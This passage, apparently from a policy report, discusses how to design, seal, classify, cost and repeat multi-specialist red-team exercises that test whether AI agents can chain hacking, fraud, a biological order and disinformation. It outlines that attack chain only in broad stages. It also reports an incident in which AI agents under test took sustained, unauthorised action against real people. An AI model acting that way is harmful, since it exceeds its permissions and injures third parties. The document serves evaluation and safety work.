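Players and graders do not need the same information. A person who attempts the whole plan has to see all of it, but a grader needs to see only the handoff being graded. The organisers can therefore seal the stages off from each other and appoint a trusted integrator, the one person who sees how they fit together:

1. The player finishes a stage and writes down what the next one needs.
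2. The integrator copies the notes word for word and passes them to the graders for that handoff.
3. The graders return their scores without learning about the rest of the plan.
4. The integrator puts the scores together and compares them with the results of complete runs.

Here is how this could work when an AI agent plays the attacker in the supplier story.

| Person | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
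| Hacker | The intrusion and the notes on the supplier's accounts | What the money will buy |
| First fraud specialist | The notes on the accounts and the attempted transfer | How the agent broke in, or what the money will buy |
| Second fraud specialist | The money available and the attempted payment for the order | Where the money came from |
| Biologist | The payment, the order and the delivery date | The theft |
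| Influence specialist | The delivery date, the likely investigators and the false news | What the agent ordered |
| Integrator | The complete log | Nothing |

The exercise uses two fraud specialists because one person grading both financial handoffs would see most of the plan. Even so, the first specialist might guess the plan's purpose if the transfer named a laboratory seller, much as an observer in *CIA v. Sims* could have guessed a researcher's name from the researcher's institution. The integrator should replace such names with neutral labels unless the graders need them to judge the handoff.

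The integrator can also spoil the test. If she tidies up the agent's notes or adds an account number it left out, she has done part of the bridging herself. She can prevent this by copying the notes word for word, but someone else must see the log to check that she did.

A second integrator would solve that problem with a fairly small increase in the risk of a leak. If each person who knows the whole plan has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent with two integrators and about 18 per cent with 20 people at a full debriefing (1 − 0.99²⁰). However, if the organisers cancel the full debriefing, the specialists can no longer suggest connections that the player missed.

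Sealing works less well with human players. In a study with 82 lone specialists in each arm, everyone who attempted the complete plan would learn it. Organisers could give most players a single handoff and reserve the complete run for AI agents and a few vetted people. This would give them good evidence about each handoff but only a rough idea of how often a person can complete all three handoffs.

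### Who gets access, and who decides?

Under staged access, organisers give fewer people access to the more sensitive material. *BioTIER* (2026), a collection of biological questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, divides its material into three sets by risk. Even biosecurity researchers need additional vetting for the most sensitive set. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could examine a company's safeguards in a controlled environment, where their time is limited, they have only the access they need, and their actions are recorded.

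In the supplier story, a statistician might receive the scores without the transcripts, while a fraud investigator spends two days reading the payment transcripts on the organisers' computers. But sorting material one item at a time misses the aggregation hazard, because the payment transcript and the order transcript might each belong in the middle tier and still reveal, when read together, how to get across the second handoff. The organisers should therefore record what each person has already seen and treat documents from the two sides of a handoff as more sensitive when one person holds both.

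Someone also has to decide what to withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that without a clear procedure, an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would record who might misuse the material, how much harm could follow, whether redaction would help, who may see it and when to reconsider the decision. A public log would list what they had restricted, along with their names. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

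One outside expert would not be enough to review a joint exercise, because a biologist might approve a sentence about payment times that a fraud investigator would remove. But a committee with an expert from every domain adds four people who know the whole plan. The organisers could instead show each expert only the passages in their own field and ask the integrators to check the connections between them.

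Reviewers can also answer Pozen's objection by testing the mosaic claim. They could give a draft public report to ten vetted specialists who know nothing about the exercise and ask them to identify the weakest check in the plan. Another ten would attempt the same task using only information that was already public. If eight of the first group succeed and only two of the second, the report probably reveals the connection. If both groups do equally well, the case for withholding the report is weaker. However, groups this small could miss a modest effect, and a real attacker would have more time.

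### What published studies leave out

Organisers can publish one report and restrict another. Executive Order 13526 directs officials to put classified material in a separate addendum, when practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends three levels of disclosure for biological tests, including red-team exercises and uplift studies, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025).

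The Forum would generally publish the research question, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Detailed methods and full threat descriptions would go only to trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay private until the developer fixed them or a set period, for example 12 months, had passed.

A public report on the supplier story could therefore give the number of runs, the players' backgrounds and the overall handoff ratio. It could also give the range of success rates across the three handoffs, 30 to 80 per cent, without identifying the hardest one. Vetted evaluators would get the results for each handoff. The bank and the seller would each learn about their own failed check.

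Published studies already withhold a good deal. RAND, for example, published scores for its red cells' biological attack plans but not the plans themselves. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their chemical and biological question sets in spring 2025. All three reports missed the same seven of 23 criteria for clear reporting. Among other omissions, they included no sample questions and did not fully explain how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the models.

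Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a test with 33 private questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, so a score is hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done elsewhere. Their review did not cover red-team exercises or uplift studies, so reporting on those may be better or worse.

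*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. For a joint exercise, the third party would need experts from every domain to judge the handoffs between domains.

Readers also need some assurance that nobody has changed the restricted report later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state their policy on hazardous information and to mention any cryptographic commitments. In the simplest kind, the organisers run the restricted report through a program that produces a short digital fingerprint, then publish the fingerprint. If they release the report years later, anyone can check it against the fingerprint. Readers could detect a changed score this way, but not a badly designed test.

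### The case against secrecy

McCaslin and colleagues argue that many model reports omit basic facts about how developers ran their tests, so outsiders cannot judge the conclusions. They write that a controlled trial like Anthropic's, which measured how much AI helped people plan and acquire biological weapons, is valuable, but less so if outsiders cannot examine its methods. They also cite companies that concealed or manipulated safety evidence. Volkswagen rigged emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

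These cases involved deliberate deception, which may be rare among AI evaluators. Honest mistakes are more likely. For example, the rules for a mock seller might be too lenient, which a real seller could spot within minutes of reading them. Sealed stages make such mistakes harder to find because fewer people can compare one part of the exercise with another.

Developers also have an interest in hiding bad results. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working closely with developers, describes a similar limit under which companies could remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Evaluators could also publish any remaining disagreements.

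*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers letting a developer block the findings altogether, as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade more companies to take part. But if companies usually block alarming results, the published record will be too reassuring, and each blocked report will be some evidence that something went wrong.

Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want developers to be more open when they say a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need to check that claim, and a description of a test the model failed should help attackers less. This argument for openness is strong for tests of one skill but weaker for joint exercises, because a plan that failed with this year's model may work with next year's, or if a human specialist steps in at the handoff where the model got stuck.

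Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it more attractive. Secrecy can also keep findings from the people who could use them. If the exercise shows that one bank's checks finish too late, other banks may have the same weakness but won't hear about it if only the participating bank gets the report. The organisers could send the other banks a short warning through FS-ISAC, telling them to compare their checking times with sellers' shipping times, without mentioning the intrusion, the biology or the false news.

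## What do classified government venues add, and what do they cost in openness?

An AI company that runs a joint exercise by itself can mostly decide whom to tell about the results. If it works with a US nuclear weapons laboratory, the government makes much of that decision, because laboratory staff may discuss some subjects only with people who hold a security clearance (official permission to see secret information). In return, the company can learn things about its model that it could not learn from any open test.

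### Checking an answer that is secret

If a chatbot gives detailed advice on designing a nuclear weapon, a university physicist may find it plausible, but the data needed to check it is secret. Even announcing that the chatbot was right would be a leak, because readers would then know which answer to trust. A national laboratory has several resources for dealing with this that an ordinary evaluator lacks.

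| What the laboratory has | How an AI test could use it |
|---|---|
| Cleared specialists | They know what a weapons programme would ask and can recognise a useful answer |
| Secret reference data | Graders can compare the model's answers with it |
| Secure computers | The model runs where neither questions nor answers can get out |
| Legal authority | Staff may keep and discuss nuclear weapons information |

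The legal authority matters because, under the Atomic Energy Act, the US government treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. A company that asked its own chatbot hard questions about warheads might get answers it had no legal right to keep.

Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to collaborate with the Department of Energy's laboratories and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. The work began in April 2024 with attempts to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a pilot programme then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

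After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations automatically. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts and that the NNSA checked the results. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, it was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing, and the company now uses it on real conversations.

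Anthropic therefore got a working safeguard without seeing all the secrets behind it. Organisers of a joint exercise could aim for something similar. In the supplier story, cleared staff might watch an AI agent face a bank's confidential fraud checks, then give the developer a short list of warning signs for the second handoff. The developer could look for those signs in ordinary use without learning the bank's rules.

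The NNSA work stayed within the nuclear field, but national laboratories employ many other kinds of specialist. At the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, researchers from several laboratories tried Claude on their own problems, from literature searches to experiment planning. They were assessing its value for ordinary science, but an organiser who needs a chemist, a biologist and a computer security specialist could find all three in one laboratory system.

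### TRAINS

In November 2024 the US government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which looked well suited to joint tests. It brought together the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy (2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, according to PNNL (2024), one of the ten. The US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, led the taskforce, and NIST (2024), the institute's parent agency, expected more agencies to join.

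According to MeriTalk, the group would cover radiological, nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other subjects. In the supplier story, the NSA could judge the intrusion and the National Institutes of Health could judge the biology. The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, could judge the order for the stand-in. It is less clear who would have judged the diverted funds, because the Treasury was not a founding member.

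The taskforce includes the right agencies, but they may not test anything together. Its announcements list the domains side by side and do not mention a scenario that runs from one to the next. The list was also shorter by 2026, when the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) gives the domains of CAISI's national security evaluations as cyber, chemical and biological.

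In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A newsletter article, *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models*, reports that TRAINS would carry out the evaluations and that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details.

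### An order about hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers, which goes roughly like this:

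1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model's hacking ability is above a threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

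The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. It also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. Companies may have felt some pressure to cooperate anyway. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they returned.

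The benchmarking process covers only one domain. A model with middling hacking skills could stay below the threshold even if it were very good at making money from someone else's intrusion. Another part of the order addresses a wider danger by telling the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI during a break-in "to further any other crime". In the supplier story, that other crime would be the theft, which comes after the first handoff.

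The Treasury's role might make the tests easier to extend, because its officials already help design them and the department knows far more about payments than the NSA does. Treasury officials could add a stage in which a fraud specialist tries to use whatever the model took from a simulated network.

### Seven pages that stay secret

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that only participating companies would see the details. Allied governments and outside researchers would not have access to them.

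Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that had not received a briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worried that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not see the reasoning behind any result.

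Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that the government is choosing which products reach the market without oversight by Congress or the public. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

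The two sides then agreed in September on what the government would produce, but at the end of October it declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of what it withheld.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
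|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security from May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

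The order requires a classified benchmarking process, but not a secret framework. A test loses much of its value if developers can train a model on the questions, but that reason for secrecy does not apply to the rules for submitting a model, which contain no questions. The framework's seven pages might still include thresholds or security arrangements that would help an attacker. The government says it cannot release even part of them, and outsiders have no way to check.

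### What happened to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The halt was not complete at first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July but includes a market value from 17 July, so it must have come out after the reported instruction.

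That report shows how much an agency can reveal without giving away a test. It gives scores with margins of error for GLM-5.2 and several American models. It also discloses that one private set contains 30 malicious hacking requests, and that the private biology questions measure whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. An outsider can therefore tell that a high score on the biology set does not prove that the model's advice would work. CAISI tested the two domains separately, so the report contains nothing about handoffs.

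By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics might influence the findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

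### The British alternative

Britain's AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and still publishes many of its results. For example, it disclosed the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, so readers could take it into account. If a similar mistake happened in the NSA's classified process, perhaps only a few officials and the developer would know.

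Money may be part of the explanation. The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. AISI's subject also makes openness easier, because the company on its range is fictional and AISI can report how many runs succeeded without publishing a map of the network. A British test of nuclear weapons knowledge would probably be as secret as an American one. AISI also chooses what to publish, so its most worrying findings may not be public.

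### Who could take part in a secret exercise?

The best argument for secrecy is realism. A classified exercise could use a bank's actual fraud rules, intelligence about how gangs behave, or software flaws the public does not know about. This would help most at the second handoff, where a mock seller may be too lenient. Secret tests are also harder for AI models to find online, so evaluators can reuse them for longer.

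But much of the realism depends on who takes part, and few of the people needed have security clearances. Hackers and nuclear physicists who work for the government usually have them, but a bank's fraud investigator or a clerk who vets a seller's customers rarely needs one. A government physicist who fills in for the investigator may know the bank's secret rules and still misjudge what its staff would do on a busy day.

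The same problem limits studies of uplift. A comparison of lone specialists with and without a model could need 164 people, and a laboratory with 40 cleared biologists willing to take part would have only about a quarter of that number. It would also struggle to recruit novices, since people with no relevant training have little reason to hold a clearance. Classified venues therefore seem better suited to testing AI agents, which need no clearance, than to studying uplift.

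Separate clearances can also make it harder to test the domains together. In the United States, permission to see the NSA's secrets does not automatically include permission to see nuclear weapon designs. Suppose only three of a taskforce's 30 cleared hackers may also see nuclear data, so only those three can grade a handoff between the two fields. If none of them is free, each agency may test its own stage and report separately, leaving the handoff untested. Secrecy also kept member governments out of part of the EU's 2017 exercise with NATO.

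Organisers who worry about aggregation hazards may welcome some of these barriers, which stop most participants from learning the whole plan. But the barriers follow the boundaries between agencies, which may not be where organisers need them. Organisers should arrange clearances for the integrators, and for at least one grader at each handoff, before they write the scenario. This may be easier in a single national laboratory than in a taskforce of six agencies.

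### Letting someone else check

Outsiders cannot repeat a classified test, so mistakes may go uncorrected for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

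Such assessors could catch a broken test or a badly chosen threshold. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing and paying the people who check one of its own agencies. The assessors would be independent of the companies but less so of the government. For joint exercises, they would also need specialists in finance and influence operations, and the centres on the list are not obviously strong in those fields.

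A bipartisan group of six House members has proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The audits would provide a second assessment of the models without disclosing the classified tests.

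The government could also publish an unclassified summary of each assessment. Executive Order 14409 already allows officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", though it does not mention the public. After a joint exercise, the summary should at least state which handoffs the evaluators tested and which domains the graders came from. Otherwise, readers might assume that a reassuring result covers fraud even if nobody who understood banking took part.

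Evaluators could make the summary easier to check by building an open version of the secret scenario, with invented fraud rules in place of the real ones, and running the same models on both. Suppose three models complete the open version in 30, 45 and 60 per cent of runs, and the secret version in 15, 25 and 40 per cent. The order is the same, so outside researchers could use the open version to roughly guess how a new model would compare with these three on the secret one. If the order differed, the evaluators would know that the invented rules had left out something important, and cleared specialists could look for it.

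## What does a multi-specialist exercise cost, and can it be repeated for each new model?

Organisers of a joint exercise have to pay for secure rooms and clearances, and for specialists to write the scenario, play it and grade it. The specialists have to repeat much of this work when a new model comes out.

### Paying for the supplier story

The time required varies widely by format. A two-hour RAND session with 10 to 16 players takes 20 to 32 person-hours of play. In RAND's 2024 study of biological attack plans, 12 three-person cells had up to 80 hours per member, which is as much as 2,880 person-hours, or 360 working days, not counting the time spent grading the plans.

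Organisers need a daily rate to estimate the cost of staff time. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, puts an experienced British hacker's fee at $125 to $190 an hour, or $1,000 to $1,520 for an eight-hour day. The table estimates the work needed for the supplier story. All the staffing figures are assumptions, including the eight graders, two for each domain.

| Cost | Assumed staff | Person-days |
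|---|---|---|
| Writing the scenario (once) | Four specialists, 15 days each | 60 |
| Building the network, bank, seller and media feed from existing software (once) | Four engineers, 60 days each | 240 |
| Isolating and monitoring the computers (once) | Two security engineers, 10 days each | 20 |
| Hazard review (once) | Five reviewers, two days each | 10 |
| Training the graders (once) | Eight graders, one day each | 8 |
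| Control cell (every run) | Five people, two days each | 10 |
| Grading (every run) | Eight graders, half a day each | 4 |
| Playing (every run) | One specialist or a mixed team of four, two days each | 2 or 8 |

Preparing the exercise takes 338 person-days. Each run then takes 16 person-days with one specialist or 22 with a mixed team. If the organisers run the exercise only once, with a mixed team, preparation is about 94 per cent of the work.

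The runs become most of the work when the exercise is large enough to detect a real difference. With 82 lone specialists using the AI system, 82 without it and 20 mixed teams, the runs take (164 × 16) + (20 × 22) = 3,064 person-days. Preparation brings the total to 3,402 person-days, which would cost about $3.4 million to $5.2 million at Bowley's rates. That is in the range of what the first TOPOFF exercise cost, before adjusting for inflation. The estimate is crude because a fraud investigator may charge more or less than a hacker, and it leaves out rent and computing.

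The control cell is the best place to save staff time. If its five members can supervise four runs at once, the 184 runs take 1,684 person-days instead of 3,064. But staff watching four players may answer some of them more carefully than others, and players in the same building may talk to each other.

Cutting the security budget would be a mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test on 28 July 2026. The AI agents being tested had access to the open internet and had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

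### What happens when mixed experts share a table

Even the right specialists may not work well together. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop that tried to combine them. Violet teaming adds questions about policy and everyday practice to finding weaknesses (red teaming) and fixing them (blue teaming). The workshop focused on AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for signs of disease.

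The organisers formed groups of four or five. They tried to give each group a biosurveillance researcher, someone who understood the technology, someone who had run or advised on government programmes, and a security expert. The groups then worked through three sessions of about an hour each:

1. As advisers to the Defense Department, they proposed a useful AI capability.
2. As well-resourced attackers, they considered whether that capability would help them.
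3. As government programme managers, they planned how to introduce it safely.

Each session started from what the group had produced in the previous one, so the workshop contained real handoffs. Some of its results depended on the mixture of people. The groups found that the proposed capabilities would make a biological attack more complicated than the alternatives. They were more worried that someone might tamper with the surveillance system to create false alarms, which is as much a computer security problem as a biological one. One group suggested phoning the laboratory to confirm any alarming result. Policy experts pointed out that a promising proposal required legal powers that the agency in the scenario lacked.

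People in the groups sometimes lacked the background to discuss each other's subjects, so conversations went off topic or stayed abstract. Batalis and colleagues suggest an introductory session or better reading material. This is good advice for a workshop but risky for a test of bridging, because a biologist who attends a talk on bank payments has learned some of what the AI system is supposed to supply. Organisers could instead train the graders and the control cell together and tell the players only the rules.

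Gaps in the scenario led some groups to spend time debating what to focus on, but those open discussions produced the most original ideas. Organisers might therefore leave gaps in the scenario while specialists are still designing it, then settle every detail before they start measuring.

A group of five and its moderator spend about 18 person-hours in such sessions, so the format takes little time. The evidence for it is limited because the organisers evaluated their own workshop, no groups of single-field experts attempted the same task for comparison, and the technology was hypothetical. The workshop is therefore more useful as a guide to running mixed groups than as proof that they find more than single-field groups.

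### Five months to build, five hours to solve

AI agents are much cheaper to test than people, but someone still has to build the environment. AISI spent about five months on Zero Energy. According to Constantin, AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

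As Thesis9 points out, the contrast is between building a test and passing it, so it doesn't mean that the model did five months of human work in an afternoon. It does show that building the test costs far more than running it. Twelve runs at the median cost of $168 come to about $2,000. Assuming four people worked on the range full time, five months is about 420 person-days, worth at least $420,000 at Bowley's rates.

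The price of a run depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's costs for a test that uses 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Failed runs add to the cost of each success. In spring 2026, Bowley estimated that each successful attack on The Last Ones, an easier range, cost $2,900 to $3,500 with Claude Mythos Preview, because only three of ten runs succeeded. He thought a human expert would be cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours. With AISI's estimate of 20 hours, the human would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. The comparison is now out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder range was roughly a twentieth of Bowley's figure for Mythos Preview.

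Organisers can roughly predict how much computing a scenario will need. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a fairly regular relationship between the time a human expert needs for a task and the tokens an agent uses. Specialists could therefore estimate the human time for each stage of the supplier story, and organisers could use those estimates to set the computing budget. A generous budget is wise, because AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). But extra computing helps little where feedback is missing or slow. An agent can retry an exploit within seconds, whereas a bank may take two days to reject a payment.

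Once the environment exists, graders are the main expense. Eighty-two agent runs at $168 each cost about $14,000. If all eight graders examine every run, they need 328 person-days, which cost at least $328,000. Software should therefore check simple facts, such as whether the money reached the seller, and the graders should examine only ten runs chosen at random. That would take 40 person-days.

AI cannot yet do the creative part of the work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models might still save time by writing the invoices and emails that fill a simulated office.

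### A year of planning

METR measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If organisers choose a scenario today and run it a year from now, the models in the exercise will have horizons about ten times as long:

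2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The trend could be slower in some fields. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Two models released since February have exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

| Planning time | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 4.7 months |
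|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.9 times |

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A change of that size would put one-year growth between 8 and 13 times. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a horizon ten times as long does not mean a model is ten times better at dealing with a bank.

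Still, organisers can easily set the difficulty wrong. Suppose the best current model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, and organisers choose a 60-hour intrusion. By the time of the exercise, new models may manage 200-hour tasks and complete the intrusion easily. METR has already had to build longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warned that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

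The supplier exercise would still be useful if the intrusion were easy, though. If every player gets through the first stage, they all reach the first handoff, and evaluators need fewer runs to measure it. A scenario about handoffs may therefore stay useful for longer than a test of one skill, at least until models can complete every handoff too.

Organisers can also prepare for faster progress by building three versions of the bank's checks and choosing between them after a trial with the newest model a few weeks before play. They should wait until then to settle on a model.

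Tests before a model's release leave even less time. AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted only four days, according to Constantin, and OpenAI published the model's system card four days after they ended. Nobody can write a scenario and recruit four kinds of specialist in four days, so a joint exercise can influence a release only if the environment is ready and the specialists have agreed to be on call beforehand.

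### Why the second exercise gives a different answer

Organisers can't compare two models by changing only the model, because human players from the last exercise already know the supplier story. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that an uplift study is not a "static benchmark that you can just rerun", since a new model requires new participants. The new biologists may be more capable than the last ones. They will probably also have had more practice with AI, which could raise their success rate even if the model had not improved.

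The model may change as well, even if its name stays the same. A researcher working on a hacking study saw "the same exact model" refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The comparison group's tools also improve as companies build AI into ordinary software, which another researcher called a "boiling frog" problem. If people without the model improve as fast as people with it, the measured uplift stays flat even though both groups become more capable of causing harm. Evaluators should therefore report each group's success rate as well as the difference between them.

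One remedy is to retest the old model alongside the new one. Suppose 30 per cent of players succeeded with the old model last year, and this year 40 per cent succeed with the old model and 55 per cent with the new one. Only 15 points of the 25-point rise come from the change of model, and the other ten come from different players, graders or conditions. Without the retest, the new model would seem to have added all 25 points.

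This check is expensive with people, because another 82 lone specialists would add 1,312 person-days, but with agents it might cost a few thousand dollars. An open-weight model is especially suitable as the old model, because organisers can keep their own copy and no company can update or withdraw it. GLM-5.2 would have been a reasonable choice in mid-2026, when AISI found that it performed about as well on cyber ranges as Opus 4.5, a leading model from November 2025.

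Graders can also become stricter or more lenient over time. Organisers can detect this by mixing old handoff notes in with the new ones, without telling the graders which are which. If the graders passed 15 of 30 old notes last year and pass 21 of the same 30 now, they have probably become more lenient, and a similar rise in the new model's score would be little evidence that the model is better. New graders should mark the old notes before they see any new ones.

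The environment may need repairs. For example, the next version of Zero Energy will have different starting points, so its scores will be hard to compare with the old ones. Running each new model on both versions for a while would show how far the scores differ.

### Cheap tests often, full exercises rarely

No developer could afford a 3,402-day exercise for every model, and the result would usually come too late. A tiered plan relies on frequent cheap tests, with expensive ones run only rarely. The possible plan below for the supplier story uses the same staffing estimates and excludes preparation.

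| Tier | When | What it involves | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | Every new model | 40 agent runs, with experts grading five | 20 person-days and about $7,000 of computing |
| Small mixed exercise | Each major model | Ten lone specialists from different domains using the model | 160 person-days |
| Full exercise | Every two or three years | Lone specialists with and without AI, plus mixed teams | 3,064 person-days |

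A developer that released ten models in a year, two of them major, would spend 520 person-days on the first two tiers, about a sixth of the person-days a full exercise would take. Ten specialists are too few to measure uplift, but they can show that a plan is possible and where people get stuck.

A developer could instead spend the money on single-domain tests. For each player, a trial of one stage might need half a day from the player, half a day from each of two graders and half a day from one member of staff. With 164 players and 40 person-days of preparation, that comes to 368 person-days. The cost of one full joint exercise would pay for about nine such trials, enough to test every domain twice with money left over.

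For a developer that has done little testing, the single-domain trials are better value than a joint exercise. They would reveal any stage where the relevant attackers nearly always fail, which might make a joint exercise unnecessary. They would also help provide the good estimates for each stage that the handoff ratio requires.

After that, further trials of the same stages add less. Suppose players complete each of the four stages 80 per cent of the time, so the expected success rate for the whole plan is about 41 per cent. If the handoff ratio is between 0.2 and 1, the actual rate is between 8 and 41 per cent. Repeating the biology trial would make its 80 per cent figure more precise but would barely narrow that range. Even a few dozen automated end-to-end runs would narrow it more, at least for agents.

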